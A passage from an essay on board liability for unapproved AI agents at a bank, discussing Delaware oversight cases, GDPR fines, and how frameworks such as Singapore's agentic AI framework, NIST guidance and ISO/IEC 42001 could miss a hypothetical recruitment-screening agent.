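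No reported Delaware decision appears to have applied the duty to an AI system. The closest cases concern cybersecurity. Shareholders sued the directors of Marriott and of the software firm SolarWinds after large breaches, and both suits were dismissed, in SolarWinds partly because the shareholders couldn't identify a law the company had broken. Judges are reluctant to punish directors for misjudging a business risk, but they don't let directors choose to break the law. As AI laws take effect, shareholders will have more laws to cite in these suits.

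Even so, a claim over the screening agent would probably fail, because a bank has reporting systems for many risks and sorting job applications is not as central to its business as food safety is to an ice-cream maker's. The case would be more serious if a shadow agent approved loans, or if the board read a report from the internal auditors that staff were running unapproved agents and did nothing. The parent company's head of personnel is at greater risk than its directors. If a recruiter told her that the agent was rejecting almost everyone over 50 and she kept it to herself, the allegations against her could closely resemble those against Fairhurst.

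### What voluntary guidance adds

Singapore published a governance framework for agentic AI in January 2026, and NIST is working on how to identify and authorise agents. ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard, describes an AI management system that outside auditors can certify.

| Guidance | What it asks of senior management | How the screening agent could escape |
|---|---|---|
| **Singapore's framework** | Decide which uses to allow, who is responsible for each agent, and which actions need human approval | Nobody asks for a decision |
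| **NIST's concept paper on agent identity** | Little directly; it is mainly for engineers | The agent uses the software firm's credentials |
| **NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023)** | Take responsibility for decisions about AI risk and fund an inventory of AI systems | Nobody enters it |
| **ISO/IEC 42001** | Set an AI policy, assign responsibilities, and regularly review audit results and performance | The bank leaves recruitment outside the scope it certifies |

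Singapore's framework fits this subject best because it deals specifically with agents, including those a company buys from others. NIST's newer work may matter more later, but Otsuka and colleagues note that its concept paper sets out five focus areas without implementation guidance, and that a US initiative on agent standards began only in February 2026. For now, NIST's older risk framework would be more useful to a board because it mentions an inventory.

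An ISO certificate covers only the activities the company chooses to include in its management system, so a bank could earn one for its customer chatbot while the screening agent ran outside that system. A director shown a certificate should ask which activities it covers.

Kurtz and Krawiecka say most organisations don't know what their AI systems can access, who is responsible for any damage, or whether following one country's rules could get them into legal trouble elsewhere. They don't cite a survey for "most", but these are good questions for a board to put to management. At this bank, only the head of recruitment could begin to answer them.

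### Does ignorance protect leaders?

Not knowing about an agent doesn't protect the bank. In December 2023, in a case about the German property company Deutsche Wohnen, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that regulators can fine a company under the GDPR only if it acted intentionally or negligently, but that its management need not have taken part in the breach or known about it. In another judgment that day, the court held that a company can also be fined for what a contractor does with personal data on its behalf. If the bank has a yearly turnover of €2 billion, it could be fined up to €80 million, or 4% of turnover, for breaching applicants' rights over automated decisions. Regulators must consider negligence when they set the amount, and having no means of finding agents is unlikely to help the bank.

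Ignorance can be a defence for individual directors, because Delaware's test depends on bad faith and a director can't consciously ignore an agent she has never heard of. Looking for agents can make her position worse. Suppose a bank's search finds 40 unapproved agents, but the bank only has the staff to fix ten this quarter. If one of the other 30 then harms somebody, the board's minutes will show that the directors knew. A cautious lawyer might tell them not to commission the search until the bank can act on the results.

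The argument against that advice is that avoiding a search can also create evidence against the board. Shareholders can inspect a Delaware company's minutes before they sue, and at Blue Bell the absence of any discussion of food safety was part of the case against the directors. Choosing not to search to avoid learning something awkward would be far closer to bad faith than finding problems and not yet having fixed them all. The court dismissed the claims against the McDonald's directors because they had responded to the problem they knew about. A board that fixed the ten most dangerous agents first and set dates for the rest would have a similar defense. In the EU, a bank's directors have even less to gain from not looking, because DORA makes them responsible for technology risk whether or not anyone has told them about a particular system.

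So a director who didn't know about one agent will often be protected, but at least at a bank, she probably won't be if she didn't know whether anyone was looking for agents. Her best protection is a regular report on what the last search covered, what it found and what management did about it. The report might still miss the screening agent, since no search finds everything, but she could show that she had tried to find out.
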